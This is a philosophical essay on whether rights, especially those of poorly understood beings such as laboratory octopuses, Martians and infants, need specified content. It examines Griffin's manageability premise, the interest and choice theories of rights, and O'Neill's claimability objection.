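# Rights for beings whose lives we cannot fully understand: must their content be specified in advance?

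## What a right is and what it means to specify its content

A right is an entitlement to do something, or to have other people do or not do something. Philosophers disagree about how definite an entitlement must be to count as a right, and the dispute matters most for beings whose lives humans understand poorly. Some hold that a right exists only if its content is definite enough to make an effective, manageable claim on others. James Griffin drew on that idea in arguing that human rights belong only to human agents.

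The laboratory octopus is one example. In September 2023 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, proposed that an ethics committee approve in advance any experiment it funds on cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. It cited growing evidence that these animals have many of the biological mechanisms needed to perceive pain, according to Scientific American's *Octopuses Used in Research Could Receive Same Protections as Monkeys*. Several veteran researchers interviewed for The Transmitter's *Knowledge gaps in cephalopod care could stall welfare standards* largely supported the proposal but did not know how to carry it out. Only one study had compared painkillers in cephalopods, and it covered a single species, the hummingbird bobtail squid. Researchers also lacked good standards for tank size, diet and care after surgery,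 and had no equivalent of the "grimace scales" used to judge distress from a rodent's face. NIH counts more than 800 cephalopod species, and each could have different needs.

Three years later the guidance was still a draft. In a September letter to the agency, Senator Booker's office (2026) complained of the delay. In November the animal-advocacy writer Mike-DefendAnimals (2026) reported in *NIH Holds Off on Final Welfare Guidance for Laboratory Cephalopods* that the agency was waiting for further standards and that committee review was encouraged but optional. The main federal policy on laboratory animals excludes cephalopods, although the agency expects institutions to follow general principles of humane care. So people widely agree that humans owe the octopus something, but they have said little about exactly what. Whether the octopus therefore has a right depends on what a right is.

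### The parts of a claim-right

The relevant kind of right is the claim-right, which consists in a duty that someone else owes the holder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the usual formula: A has a claim that B do φ if and only if B has a duty to A to do φ. Here A is the holder, B is the duty-bearer, and φ is the content of the right, the action or omission that B owes A. When an employee has a claim to wages, for example, the employer is the duty-bearer and the content is payment of the wages. The formula leaves out the right's ground, the reason the holder has it. The employee's ground is a contract, but a child's right against abuse needs no contract, and everyone else is a duty-bearer.

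The ground of a right is easy to confuse with its content. In *The Nature of Rights*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1988) gives the example of the right to personal security. It rests on a person's interest in being safe and supports duties such as not assaulting or imprisoning the holder, but it does not require others to prevent every accident. Someone can therefore be clear about the ground of a right and unclear about its content, as seems to be the case with the octopus. If it has a right, an obvious ground is its interest in avoiding pain, but it is unclear what that interest requires of the people who run the laboratory.

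The word "to" in the formula also matters, because not every duty is owed to somebody. A rich person may have a duty to give to charity without owing the money to any particular recipient. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, observed that people have duties regarding buildings and lawns that are not duties to the buildings or lawns. Breaking a duty owed to someone wrongs that individual and normally calls for apology or compensation. Laws against cruelty to animals show how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of duty apart. The law professor Louis Schwartz read them as protecting the feelings of people who cannot bear to see a dog tortured. Feinberg found this reading artificial, since those people are upset because they think the dog deserves protection for its own sake. But he also held that even if a statute aims to benefit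 animals, it does not directly follow that they have legal rights.

Legal rights derive from the laws of a particular society, while moral rights rest on moral reasons. A legislature can create or withhold a legal right, but it can only recognise or fail to recognise any moral right that exists. An octopus, for example, could have a moral right against painful treatment that American policy ignores. It therefore helps to distinguish the existence conditions of a right, meaning what must be true for the right to exist, from what people need in order to recognise or enforce it.

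Having rights is also more than having moral standing, which means counting morally for one's own sake. *Animal Rights*, a survey chapter in a handbook on the philosophy of rights, quotes the philosopher Carl Cohen, who accepted that animals "surely ought not to be made to suffer needlessly" but denied that they have rights, because they cannot make autonomous moral judgements. If animals have standing but no rights, farming them is wrong only to the extent that it is inhumane, whereas even humane meat production might be unjust if they have a right to life. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 requires the government to have regard to the welfare of sentient animals but does not recognise them as having rights. Sentient animals are those that can have experiences that feel good or bad to them, and the Act counts octopuses among them.

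### Interests, choices and representatives

Two theories compete to explain what rights do for those who hold them. The interest theory holds that rights protect the holder's interests. In Raz's version, the most widely cited, X has a right if and only if X is capable of having rights and some aspect of X's well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason to place one or more other people under a duty. The phrase "other things being equal" allows for conflicting considerations, so free speech can be a right even though it does not include a right to libel people. Apart from corporations and other artificial persons, an individual is capable of having rights only if its well-being has ultimate value, meaning value that does not derive from a contribution to something else.

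Raz illustrates the test with a man who is deeply attached to his dog. If the dog's life is valuable only as part of what makes the man's life good, people may have duties to protect the dog, much as they have duties to protect works of art, but the dog has no rights. Someone who thinks the dog's own well-being has ultimate value can credit the dog with rights. The definition does not settle which view is right. Nor does it require a right-holder to be able to claim or waive anything, so an infant or an octopus is not ruled out for lacking that ability.

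The choice theory, also called the will theory, does rule them out. Pomona College's teaching notes *A Choice Theory of Rights* (2024) summarise and quote the 1955 essay in which H. L. A. Hart defended the theory. For Hart, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. The holder can either insist that the other person perform the duty or release them from it. One argument for this view is that benefit alone seems to pick out the wrong holder. If X promises Y to look after Y's mother, the mother benefits, but Hart says that the right belongs to Y, who can release X from the promise. Hart agreed that people have duties not to mistreat babies and animals, but he thought that calling these duties rights was "an idle use" of the word because it added nothing to talk of duties.

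Both theories have trouble with ordinary beliefs about rights. The choice theory implies that infants and comatose adults have no right against torture, and that nobody has a right they cannot waive, such as the right not to be enslaved. A defender can reply that a parent exercises the infant's control on its behalf. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to explain without circularity what it is to exercise control for another right-holder. The interest theory has difficulty with rights that serve other people. For example, a journalist's right to conceal a source exists largely because the public needs a free press. Raz answers that the journalist's interest still justifies the duty, because protecting it serves the public. Rowan Cruft, in *Human rights as rights*, calls this "an admission of defeat", since it means the journalist's own interest is not sufficient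 to justify the duty.

The journalist's case is a weaker objection to the interest theory when the rights in question are those of animals. It involves a role that exists for the sake of others, and Cruft's further counter-examples include traffic rules and the ownership of a pen. Cruft accepts that basic protections, such as the right not to be dismembered, are plausibly justified by what they do for the holder alone. An octopus's right against severe pain would resemble the right against dismemberment more than the journalist's privilege. The choice theory, by contrast, has the same trouble with octopuses as it has with infants.

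In his 1974 essay, Feinberg tries to keep the link between rights and claims without requiring right-holders to make their own claims. He holds that to have a right is to have a claim to something and against someone. Animals cannot go to court or understand that someone has violated their rights, but neither can babies, and courts enforce babies' rights through representatives. Feinberg sees no reason why a representative could not act for an animal in the same way. If a trustee embezzles money left for a dog's care, it seems natural to say that a lawyer who pursues the trustee is asserting the dog's rights.

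One objection is that representatives need instructions, which no dog can give. Feinberg replies that some agents merely pass on their principal's words, while others, such as trustees and lawyers, use their own judgement on the principal's behalf. The principal may not need to do anything for this second kind of agent to act. Courts, for example, sometimes appoint a lawyer for a defendant who does not want one. Feinberg allows that letting people speak for animals might be unwise, but holds that the idea is not incoherent.

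Feinberg argues that a representative can make claims on behalf of a dog, which cannot speak, but not on behalf of a rock, because a representative has to represent interests and a rock has none. People may have a duty to maintain the Taj Mahal, but they do not do so for its own sake, because it has no good of its own. In Feinberg's view, interests are built out of wants and aims, which require at least rudimentary beliefs, so plants have no interests, while many of the higher animals do. Under his interest principle, the beings that can have rights are exactly those that have, or can have, interests. Alasdair Cochrane (2012), in *From human rights to sentient rights*, defends the same argument against the worry that it would give rights to traffic lights and electricity pylons, and puts the boundary at sentience.

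The interest principle establishes only that a being *can* have rights. To conclude that animals do have them, Feinberg adds a moral premise that people ought to treat animals humanely for the animals' own sake, as something due to them. He suspected that most people already believe this. The argument also has a practical gap for unfamiliar animals. Feinberg says that a representative who acts without instructions needs great skill, and much of the skill needed to represent an octopus does not yet exist. Its representatives can therefore be expected to make mistakes, but that does not show that the octopus has nothing to represent.

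### Three ways to specify content

The demand that a right have "specified" content can mean at least three things:

- The content is *settled*: there is a fact about what the holder is entitled to.
- The content is *known*: someone knows that fact.
- The content is *laid down*: a public rule states it.

A right's content can be settled, known or written into a rule, and pain relief after surgery on an octopus shows how these differ. Suppose researchers owe the animal a dose that relieves its pain without harming it. Such a dose may well exist for a given species and operation, in which case this part of the content is settled. But nobody knew the dose when The Transmitter asked about suitable painkillers. "We have no idea what that would be in a cephalopod," said Clifton Ragsdale, a neurobiologist at the University of Chicago. No American rule specified a dose either. An agency could write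 such a rule tomorrow by copying the figure for mice, without anyone having learned whether the dose worked. Knowledge can also run ahead of rules. Trevor Wardill, who studies cephalopods at the University of Minnesota, said that experienced researchers see at once when an animal is unwell, because it changes colour, hides or releases ink. There was no standard way to teach newcomers this skill, let alone write it into a regulation.

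The example is a little too neat in one respect. Which dose relieves pain is a pharmacological question, but whether researchers owe the octopus full relief or only as much as the experiment permits is a moral one. Even a complete account of octopus biology would not answer the moral question. *Animal Rights* draws the same distinction, treating uncertainty about which rights animals have as partly moral and partly descriptive. Someone who objects that nobody can specify an animal's rights may therefore mean that we don't know enough biology or that we disagree about morality, and experiments could resolve only the first problem.

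Two questions need separate answers. The first is whether a right can exist before its content has been specified, in any of these senses. The second is whether difficulty in understanding a form of life, the characteristic way a kind of being lives, justifies withholding rights from those who live it. A philosopher could insist that content must be settled and still grant the octopus rights, since there can be a correct dose even if no human knows it. Another could agree with Raz that a right can give rise to new duties as circumstances change, and so accept that human rights can exist with much of their content open, yet refuse rights to creatures so strange that nobody can tell what would benefit them. A choice theorist would deny the octopus rights even if scientists understood its needs perfectly and a detailed code set them all out.

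Cochrane offers a case in which neither question causes much difficulty. Every sentient creature has an interest in not suffering excruciating pain for someone else's amusement. The interest is weighty, the amusement is trivial and the duty is easy to fulfil, so Cochrane concludes that all sentient creatures have at least this right, whatever disagreements remain about rights to liberty or life. The example is persuasive partly because the duty requires so little. A person can refrain from torturing an octopus for fun without knowing what it eats or how large a tank it needs, whereas a laboratory that keeps one has to know both.

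## James Griffin's argument for confining human rights to human agents

James Griffin, a moral philosopher at Oxford, wrote *On Human Rights* (2008) to give the term "human right" a more definite sense. He thought people used it so loosely that it was hard to tell when anyone was using it wrongly, partly because the label is so useful. A group that persuades others to accept its main concern as a human right is on the way to making it law, and its members can demand it as their due instead of requesting it as a kindness. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 even includes a right to periodic paid holidays. The philosopher Mark Platts (2010), in *¿Quiénes tienen derechos humanos?* ("Who has human rights?"), shares Griffin's worry. Even if paid holidays for everyone are highly desirable, it does not follow that everyone has a right to them.

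Griffin's remedy was to say what human rights protect. His answer also limits who can have them.

### Personhood and its three values

Griffin starts from the familiar idea that human rights are rights people have simply in virtue of being human, and asks what it is about being human that matters. His answer is that human beings reflect on their lives, form pictures of what a good life would be, and try to realise those pictures. He calls this capacity normative agency, and he uses "personhood" for the status of those who have it. Human rights protect personhood, which Griffin breaks down into three values:

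- Autonomy is choosing one's own path through life, free from domination or control by anyone else.
- Minimum provision is having the education and information that make a choice real, together with the resources and capabilities needed to act on it.
- Liberty is being able to pursue what one sees as a worthwhile life without others forcibly stopping one.

Griffin derives most of the conventional list of human rights from these values. An agent must be alive and reasonably secure, so there are rights to life and to security of person. People need some education to choose between ways of living, and freedom of expression and worship to follow many of the ways they might choose. Torture attacks a person's ability to decide something and stick to the decision.

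By the same test, some other serious wrongs do not violate human rights. Griffin imagines a failed marriage in which one partner treats the other coldly and cruelly for years. The victim could suffer much more in total than someone tortured briefly, but Griffin holds that the cruelty violates the victim's human rights only once it begins to undermine their capacity to function as an agent. On his account, human rights protect the fairly austere life of a normative agent, and a flourishing life requires much more.

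In *Human Rights, Human Agency and Respect*, Rowan Cruft gives two reasons in favour of Griffin's choice to base human rights on agency rather than on pain, love or language. The first is that agency seems both morally important and distinctive of humans, whereas the capacity to suffer is important but not distinctive, and linguistic and technical skills are distinctive but less obviously important. The second is that the language of rights seems especially suited to agency. In cases like Hart's example of a promise to look after someone's mother, breaking the promise may harm the mother more, but it more obviously disrespects the person who had reasons for accepting it. These are good reasons for a theory of *human* rights to concentrate on agency, but they do not show that other rights must rest on it, and Cruft accepts that people also speak of rights held by animals and babies.

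Griffin treats agency as a threshold. Some people reason better than others, but everyone above the threshold has the same status and the same human rights. Platts compares this to baldness, which comes in degrees even though everyone who isn't bald is equally not bald. Similarly, those below Griffin's threshold might still have some degree of agency, which becomes important when he turns to children.

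### Practicalities and the manageability premise

Personhood leaves the limits of many rights unclear. Griffin's example is the right to security of person. Pricking someone's finger against their will seems too slight to violate a human right, while removing one of their kidneys by force seems a plain violation. But either person could still form and pursue a conception of a worthwhile life, though the one who lost a kidney would need a few weeks to recover. A right that forbade only the destruction of agency would therefore permit both acts, and one that forbade every unwanted contact with the body would rule out both. The line should fall somewhere between the two acts, but the idea of normative agency does not determine where.

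Griffin therefore adds a second ground for human rights, which he calls practicalities: universal facts about human nature and human societies, especially the limits of human understanding and motivation. To guide people's behaviour, the line between respecting a right and violating it must be clear, and so cannot "take too many complicated bends". It should also leave a generous safety margin, because people tend to interpret rules in their own favour. Suppose a rule allowed officials to take organs whenever the victim would recover fully. Officials would have to predict each recovery, and a shortage of kidneys would tempt them to be too optimistic. A rule against taking any organ by force is easier to follow and harder to abuse, even though it also forbids some removals that would leave the victim's agency intact.

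Griffin argues that a human right exists only if it protects an essential feature of human standing and practicalities give it a determinate content. The second condition rests on what can be called the manageability premise: a human right exists only if its content is definite enough to make it an effective, socially manageable claim on others.

Griffin's premise concerns the sense of the term "human right", and what would give it enough content for people to use it and act on it. By "effective" and "manageable" he does not mean that a right needs courts or police to enforce it. A prisoner under a government that tortures people with impunity still has a right not to be tortured, because it is clear enough what others must not do to him. In *Simply in Virtue of Being Human*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2008) also rejects the idea that a human right is not really a right unless the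 victim can obtain a remedy. He replies that human rights are rights, so if people can have them without a remedy, not every right comes with one.

Gardner, commenting on two 2001 articles in which Griffin had already introduced practicalities, thinks it awkward to call practicalities "grounds". A practicality helps to justify a right without appearing in its content. For example, the danger of a slippery slope may be a reason for giving people a generous right to a fair trial, but it does not give anyone a right to the absence of slippery slopes. This seems correct. If practicalities mainly shape the boundary of a right, a being to whom human practicalities do not apply could still have the features that make the right worth having.

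### Two arguments about Martians

Griffin's account excludes most non-human animals before practicalities become relevant. He allows that the great apes may share more of human nature than people used to think, but finds no evidence that any species except *Homo sapiens* forms and pursues conceptions of a worthwhile life. On his view, an octopus lacks human rights because it is not a normative agent, regardless of how well anyone understands its life.

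Martians are a harder case, because they might be normative agents. Griffin thinks it almost certain that some intelligent creatures elsewhere in the universe are. If human rights protect normative agency, why should those creatures not have them? He gives two answers, and although they appear close together, they depend on different claims. One appeals to human ignorance. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument from ignorance is:

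1. Human rights protect normative agency, and autonomy is part of normative agency.
2. The only autonomy that we understand is human autonomy. We do not know what it is like to be a Martian.
3. Unless we understand a being's autonomy, we cannot say what others must do to protect it.
4. So we cannot say what a Martian's human rights would be rights to.
5. So we should confine human rights to human agents.

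The remark about Martians recalls Thomas Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat, but the difficulty of imagining an alien's experience is not enough to support Griffin's argument. He also needs step 3, which is doubtful. To count Martians as normative agents, we would already have to know that they form plans for their lives and try to carry them out. That is enough to suggest that killing them or locking them up would usually interfere with their agency. Such Martians might also be able to tell us what they wanted.

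The move from step 4 to step 5 is also large. It requires a demanding version of the manageability premise, on which a right cannot exist until someone *knows* its content. If the content only has to be settled, a Martian's rights might have a definite content that human beings had not yet discovered. At most, the argument from ignorance justifies not listing Martian rights yet. It gives no reason to think that Martians have none, and it would weaken as people learned more about them.

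Griffin's other answer, the argument from difference, relies on practicalities:

1. A human right exists only if its content is definite enough to make it an effective, socially manageable claim on others.
2. Personhood does not make the content definite enough by itself, so practicalities must help.
3. Practicalities are facts about human nature and human societies.
4. Some of these facts may be special to human life.
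5. So the practicalities that fix the content of human rights may not fix the content of rights for other agents, or may fix it differently.
6. So we should confine human rights to human agents.

This argument starts from a more plausible premise. Suppose that Martians regrew their organs overnight and felt nothing during the operation. A rule about kidneys that suited human beings might give Martians far more protection than they needed, while leaving some vulnerable part of them unprotected. But this would be a reason to give Martians a different rule. It would be a reason to give them no rights only if nothing in their own nature or societies could make their rights definite, and Griffin offers no evidence for that.

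Some practicalities concern those who owe the duty, such as their tendency to bend the rules in their own favour. Human officials would be just as prone to this if human beings encountered Martians, so there would be the same case for clear lines and wide safety margins. Only the practicalities that concern the right-holder, such as how its body recovers from injury, would have to change.

Cruft raises a deeper objection to making rights depend on the limitations of duty-bearers. Griffin appeals to those limitations to explain why we may not kill one innocent person to save five others. He argues that because people calculate consequences badly and have limited motivation, "Don't deliberately kill the innocent" is the only moral life available to beings like us. Cruft asks us to imagine archangels, who reason perfectly and without bias. It still seems wrong for archangel surgeons to sacrifice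 one healthy archangel patient to save five. If so, the patient's nature explains the protection better than the surgeons' weaknesses do. The example suggests that practicalities have less to do with whether a being has rights at all. Human weakness could still affect where the exact line goes, so the example does not refute Griffin's account of the finger and the kidney.

Griffin's two arguments are also hard to combine. The less we know about Martians, the less reason we have to believe that their practicalities differ from ours, and once we know how they differ, we also know something about what their rights should contain. Griffin claims only that practicalities *may* be special to human life, and that possibility supports only a cautious conclusion.

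Griffin's conclusion is fairly cautious. He allows that if we met other intelligent agents, we might have to consider how to adapt human rights to fit them. He also does not think that a being without human rights lacks moral protection, and he complains of a "destructive modern tendency to turn all important moral matters into matters of rights". He is therefore not giving permission to treat aliens badly in the Martian passage. But he does treat poor understanding of a form of life as a reason to withhold at least the title of human rights, and that reason could be used against many other beings.

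### Whether a right can exist before its content is clear

The manageability premise is hard to interpret because Griffin seems to say two different things about it. On page 38 he says that without a determinate line we are reluctant to say that a right yet exists. On page 97 he says that one can know that a right exists without being clear what it is a right to. The later remark comes in a chapter about who owes the duties that match human rights, a question on which Onora O'Neill has challenged defenders of welfare rights. If a right must have definite content to exist, it is hard to see how someone could know that it exists without knowing clearly what that content is.

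Griffin's distinction between basic and derived rights offers one way to reconcile pages 38 and 97. The basic rights are the most abstract human rights, those to autonomy, liberty and minimum provision, and they come directly from the values of personhood. Derived rights are more specific and result from applying these values with increasing attention to circumstances. A free press, for example, protects liberty and autonomy in a society where people learn about politics from newspapers. One could therefore know that there is a basic right to liberty and still be unsure which specific rights follow from it. On this reading, page 97 is about basic rights and page 38 is about derived ones.

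But basic rights are the least definite. If the right to liberty can exist before anyone has worked out its limits, then manageability is an existence condition for derived rights at most, and Griffin would need a separate reason for denying Martians a basic right to liberty. If manageability is also an existence condition for basic rights, the distinction between basic and derived rights has not removed the conflict.

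We can also reconcile the two passages by distinguishing settled content from known content. I may know that a will names an heir without knowing whom it names. Similarly, someone could be confident that facts about human nature settle the limits of the right to security of person without having worked out what those limits are. On this reading, the limits must be settled (p. 38), but people need not know them (p. 97). This is the better reading, since it preserves the premise for all human rights. However, it removes the support for the argument from ignorance. If we can know that humans have a right before we know what it requires, we can't infer that Martians lack a right merely because we don't know what it would require.

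On a weaker reading, Griffin is only describing how people are inclined to talk. The words "reluctant" and "yet" are mild, and they fit his aim of improving the use of a term. But reluctance to call something a right is a weak reason to deny that the right exists.

### Infants and people with severe disabilities

Griffin applies the agency requirement to human beings as well. He tentatively concludes that infants, people in an irreversible coma, people with advanced dementia and people with severe mental disabilities do not have human rights. Children acquire these rights in stages as they acquire agency.

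Griffin acknowledges that his case is partly a stipulation about how to use the term "human rights". Ordinary usage has so few agreed criteria that examining it more closely will not settle whether a newborn has human rights. People therefore have to choose, and Griffin thinks discussion would improve if they reserved the term for normative agents. He considers extending it to infants because they are vulnerable, or because harming them is so grave a wrong, but many grave wrongs do not violate human rights. He also considers basing human rights on needs, the things people must have to avoid harm, but objects that harm covers too much, including the misery of a cruel marriage. He believes infants lose little by the exclusion, because adults can have the weightiest obligations towards them, and infants may have other moral rights that are "for all practical purposes just as good" as human rights.

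A stipulation cannot be false, but it can have bad effects or fit poorly with the rest of a theory. Helen Ryland (2022), in *Whose rights are they anyway?*, focuses on the effects of Griffin's. She points out that human rights belong to every person, guarantee minimum standards, usually outweigh competing considerations and place a strong duty on the state to uphold them. If the other rights of infants lack any of these features, infants have less protection than adults. If those rights have all of them, Ryland argues, Griffin has in effect given infants human rights.

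Griffin could reply that equally strong rights can rest on different grounds, as a right created by contract and a right against assault do. He could then reserve the name "human right" for those that rest on agency. I think this answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that the name makes no difference. Griffin observed that calling something a human right helps to make it law and gives people the standing to demand it. If adults gain those advantages from the label, withholding it from infants and disabled people deprives them of something.

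Ryland also objects to the special treatment of children. She imagines Anne, a child who is gaining agency, and Brad, a man with dementia who is losing it. At some moment they might have the same abilities. If Anne has some human rights at that moment because she will later become a full agent, while Brad has none, the only difference between them is whether their agency is increasing or declining. Ryland compares discriminating on this basis to sexism and racism. Her objection works against a theory based on potential, but Griffin also says that young children already have "some degree of agency". If that is what matters, he can treat Anne and Brad alike. But people must then be able to lose human rights in stages as well as acquire them, and the threshold that was supposed to make the term "human right" clear becomes much less sharp.

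Cruft objects to how Griffin explains the duties that remain. Griffin says that we should respect people with dementia out of "deep respect for the full persons they once were", and that anyone who feels no such respect has "grossly defective feelings". Cruft allows that he may be misreading Griffin, but the passage seems to make the duty depend on the person's past and on the character of whoever is looking after them. Humiliating someone who has had severe mental disabilities all their life is disrespectful to that person, whether or not they were ever a full agent. Explaining the wrong in any other way treats a duty owed to that person as merely a duty regarding them.

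Platts finds a difficulty in Griffin's theory even for people who can reason perfectly well. When he heard Griffin lecture on it, he thought of Diane Pretty, a British woman with motor neurone disease who had gone to court over her wish for help to die. Griffin says that an alert person trapped in a body that does not function is indisputably a person with rights, and that others may have a duty to act as that person's arms and legs. Yet he also says that agency includes deliberation, choice and action, and that the values behind human rights are absent if any of these is missing. Someone who cannot act would then seem not to qualify for human rights.

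Griffin argues that a right to liberty includes help in exercising one's agency, such as artificial limbs or guide dogs. According to Platts, this answers the wrong question, because it describes what a right-holder is entitled to and does not show that a person who cannot act is a right-holder. Griffin has a partial reply, because elsewhere he says that having human rights depends on the *capacities* for autonomy and liberty, while the rights also protect the exercise of those capacities. Pretty could certainly form a view of her own life and death. But the reply works only if "capacity" means the mental part of agency, and then Griffin has to give up the claim that all the parts of agency are necessary.

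Platts proposes a wider basis for human rights, one that includes needs, interests and vulnerabilities. His example is a Roald Dahl story in which a man survives only as a brain in a basin, connected to one working eye, and his wife enjoys blowing cigarette smoke at the eye. Her cruelty cannot reduce his power to act, because he has none left. It exploits the vulnerability this creates, which seems to be exactly what makes it so bad. To keep the list of rights from growing without limit, Platts requires that there be a strong enough moral argument for giving the interest special legal protection, and that the protection be feasible. A right against ordinary unkindness between spouses fails this test, because policing it would destroy privacy.

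This is a better response to inflation than Griffin allows, because it limits the list of rights without requiring every right-holder to be an agent. But at the end of his article, Platts considers theories that tie rights to expectations and to a reasoned response when others disappoint them. He suspects that such theories would exclude infants, people with severe lifelong mental disabilities and members of other species. His own examples seem to count against that suspicion, since all of these beings can have needs and vulnerabilities, but he leaves the matter for another occasion.

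### Who has a right and why

Gardner points out that the phrase "simply in virtue of being human" can state either a condition for having a right or a reason for having it. As a condition, it means that all and only human beings have the right. As a reason, it means that people have the right *because* they are human. Gardner's neighbours have a right of way across his garden because of what a building company wrote into the sale of two houses. They are human, but being human is neither the condition for this right nor the reason they have it.

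To see how conditions and reasons are connected, Gardner considers what he calls plain moral rights, which no institution has created, rather than legal rights, which legislators and judges can design badly. Plain moral rights "have exactly the size and shape that they are justified in having", so the reasons for such a right determine who has it, what it covers and when it applies. If the only reason for freedom of expression were that it protects democratic institutions, people who did not live in democracies would normally have no moral right to it. If being human were the whole reason for a right, all humans and only humans would have it.

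All humans might have a right without having it because they are human. In one society family life matters mostly because households are economic units, and in another because people's sense of who they are depends on their families. These different reasons can support much the same right. People who disagree about ultimate values also benefit from having common rights to reason from, and this benefit can help to justify a shared version. Gardner's example is English law, which he says treats a fetus, roughly, as acquiring a right to life at twenty-four weeks. People with different views about viability or pain can agree on that line, which is itself a reason for drawing it there.

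Griffin, by contrast, expects a universal right to have a universal justification. Gardner thinks this leaves him with either too few rights or an inflated idea of humanity. People on a polar expedition can treat one another as human beings without courts, so humanity alone does not explain the right to a fair trial. Similarly, a monk's life is no less human without a family. To recover most of the usual list of human rights, Griffin has to build something close to an ideal of personal autonomy into the idea of being human, and many people in history had no opportunity to live up to that ideal.

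Gardner was writing about differences between human beings, but his reasoning also weakens the argument from difference. If a right to family life can rest on economics in one place and identity in another, a human and a Martian could have the same right for different reasons. Whether a Martian has a right against torture depends on why torture is wrong, if a right's justification determines who has it. If torture is wrong because it breaks an agent's will, Martian agents have the right. If it is wrong because it causes agony, any animal that can feel agony has the right too, which is close to the position Cochrane defends. Gardner thinks that animals, if they have rights, must have a right to protection from torture.

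Griffin could reply that manageability is one of the reasons that determine a right's content. A claim that nobody can understand or follow does little good, so there is less reason to recognise it. Gardner's account leaves room for this kind of consideration, but he holds that the value of agreement can only select one line from several that are already morally acceptable, as with the twenty-four weeks. He would prefer no agreement to an immoral one. If the same limit applies to manageability, the need for a clear rule can help to decide how much protection a being's body should have, but the simplicity of a rule that covered only humans cannot justify leaving the being out.

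## Whether a right exists before anyone is assigned the duty

Griffin's manageability premise requires a right to be an effective claim on others. He was mainly concerned with what such a claim demands, but somebody must also have the duty to meet it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that many supposed human rights, such as those to food or medical care, fail this requirement because nobody can say who must provide these goods until institutions assign the duty.

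An imaginary case can test O'Neill's argument. Suppose customs officers open a shipment at a port and find a live cuttlefish in a small tank. Biologists have barely studied its species. It refuses the shrimp the officers offer and is getting thinner, so it plainly needs something. The importer has disappeared. The officers, a public aquarium and a university could each help, but no rule or contract requires anyone to find out what the animal needs. Assume, with Cochrane, that sentient animals can have rights and that cuttlefish are sentient. Does this one have a right to suitable food?

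### O'Neill's claimability objection

O'Neill relies on a distinction, associated with Immanuel Kant, between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty specifies who must do what for whom. A borrower has a perfect duty to repay a lender, and everyone has a perfect duty to everyone else not to assault them. An imperfect duty leaves more to the judgement of the person who has it. People who ought to help those in need can usually choose whom to help, when and how much. O'Neill holds that only perfect duties have matching rights, and that neglecting an imperfect duty is wrong but does not wrong any particular individual.

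Applied to food, the argument runs as follows:

1. A right exists only if it is claimable, meaning that it is clear enough who owes the matching duty and what they owe.
2. Before any institution assigns the duty to provide food, nothing singles out particular people as the ones who owe it to a given hungry person.
3. The duty cannot fall on everyone either. Nobody can feed the whole world, and it would be absurd for each person to owe every hungry person a tiny fraction of a meal.
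4. What people do have is an imperfect duty to help some of those in need.
5. Someone who fulfils this duty by helping other people has not wronged the hungry person they did not help.
6. So until an institution assigns the duty, the hungry person has no identifiable violator to complain of, and no right to food.

O'Neill gives the example of a woman who receives no maternity benefits. She can say that someone has violated her right to them, but if no one has allocated the duty to provide them, she has nowhere to take her complaint. Rettig (2022), in *Defending the "claimability objection" from non-conventional arguments*, sides with O'Neill and stresses that the uncertainty about who violated the right is systematic, so a lawyer could not resolve it by looking up missing information.

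The objection does not apply to the right not to be tortured, because everyone can respect that right at once by not torturing anybody. Neither O'Neill nor Griffin requires the right to be enforceable. Everyone at the port can likewise refrain from tormenting the cuttlefish, and an officer who burned it with a cigarette would be an identifiable violator. But there may be no identifiable violator if it starves because nobody looked into its diet.

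This contrast between torture and hunger is less sharp than it first appears. Protecting people from torture requires police, courts and prisons, and before institutions exist nobody in particular has the duty to provide them. The right to food also includes some duties of restraint, such as not preventing women from working outside the home. Stephanie Collins (2016), in *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights*, still thinks there is an important difference, because a torture victim who may have no definite claim to a rescuer does have one against the torturer, while a hungry person seems to have no definite claim to food against anyone. Etinson (2013), in *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction*, argues that the objection naturally applies to abstract rights rather than welfare rights.

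When an animal is held captive, a duty of restraint can become a duty to investigate, and that duty falls on whoever holds the animal. Jesse Tomalty's *On subsistence and human rights* (2012) defends a minimal human right to subsistence, a right not to be deprived of access to the means of subsistence. Like the right against torture, it requires only restraint. The importer apparently deprived the cuttlefish of its food by having it taken from the sea, and whoever keeps it in the tank prolongs the deprivation. They could end it by returning the animal to water where it can hunt. If they cannot do that, they have to find out what it eats.

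This is a good answer when somebody has caused the need. It would not help a sick cuttlefish that had drifted into the harbour on its own, and it does not settle whether the aquarium or the university owes anything if the officers cannot cope.

### Whether imperfect duties can match rights

Amartya Sen (2004), an economist and philosopher, argues that rights can correspond to imperfect duties as well as perfect ones. A freedom can be the subject of a human right if it is important enough and other people can do enough to secure it. Freedom from assault and the freedom to get necessary medical care meet both conditions. Freedom from calls by neighbours one detests is not important enough. Tranquillity may be very important, but other people have too little influence over it. When a freedom meets both conditions, Sen holds that anyone in a position to help secure it has a duty to give reasonable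 consideration to doing so. They should consider how much difference they could make, what others are likely to do and their own other commitments.

Sen's example is the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. As he tells it, many neighbours watched from their apartments and did nothing. This account is disputed, but Sen's point does not depend on the details. He distinguishes three wrongs: Genovese lost her freedom, and right, not to be attacked; the murderer violated a perfect duty; and the neighbours violated an imperfect duty to consider seriously what help they could give. Sen thinks the imperfect duty corresponds to her right as much as the perfect one does. He adds that French law makes it a crime to fail to help in some cases, even though it is hard to say exactly what the law requires.

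This shows that a vague duty can still be a duty. But the neighbours are a favourable case for Sen, because they were nearby and could have called the police. Someone starving in a distant country has millions of possible helpers, most of whom could reasonably decide to help somebody else. Hope (2013) argues in *Subsistence Needs, Human Rights, and Imperfect Duties* that many of the most pressing demands created by subsistence needs are plausibly of this kind, and so cannot correspond to a natural right.

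Collins makes a more precise objection, that if people owe a hungry person only reasonable consideration, then that person has a right to consideration, not food. Suppose the aquarium's director hears about the cuttlefish, considers its case and reasonably decides that the only available vet should treat an injured turtle instead. The director has done what Sen asks, but the cuttlefish may still starve.

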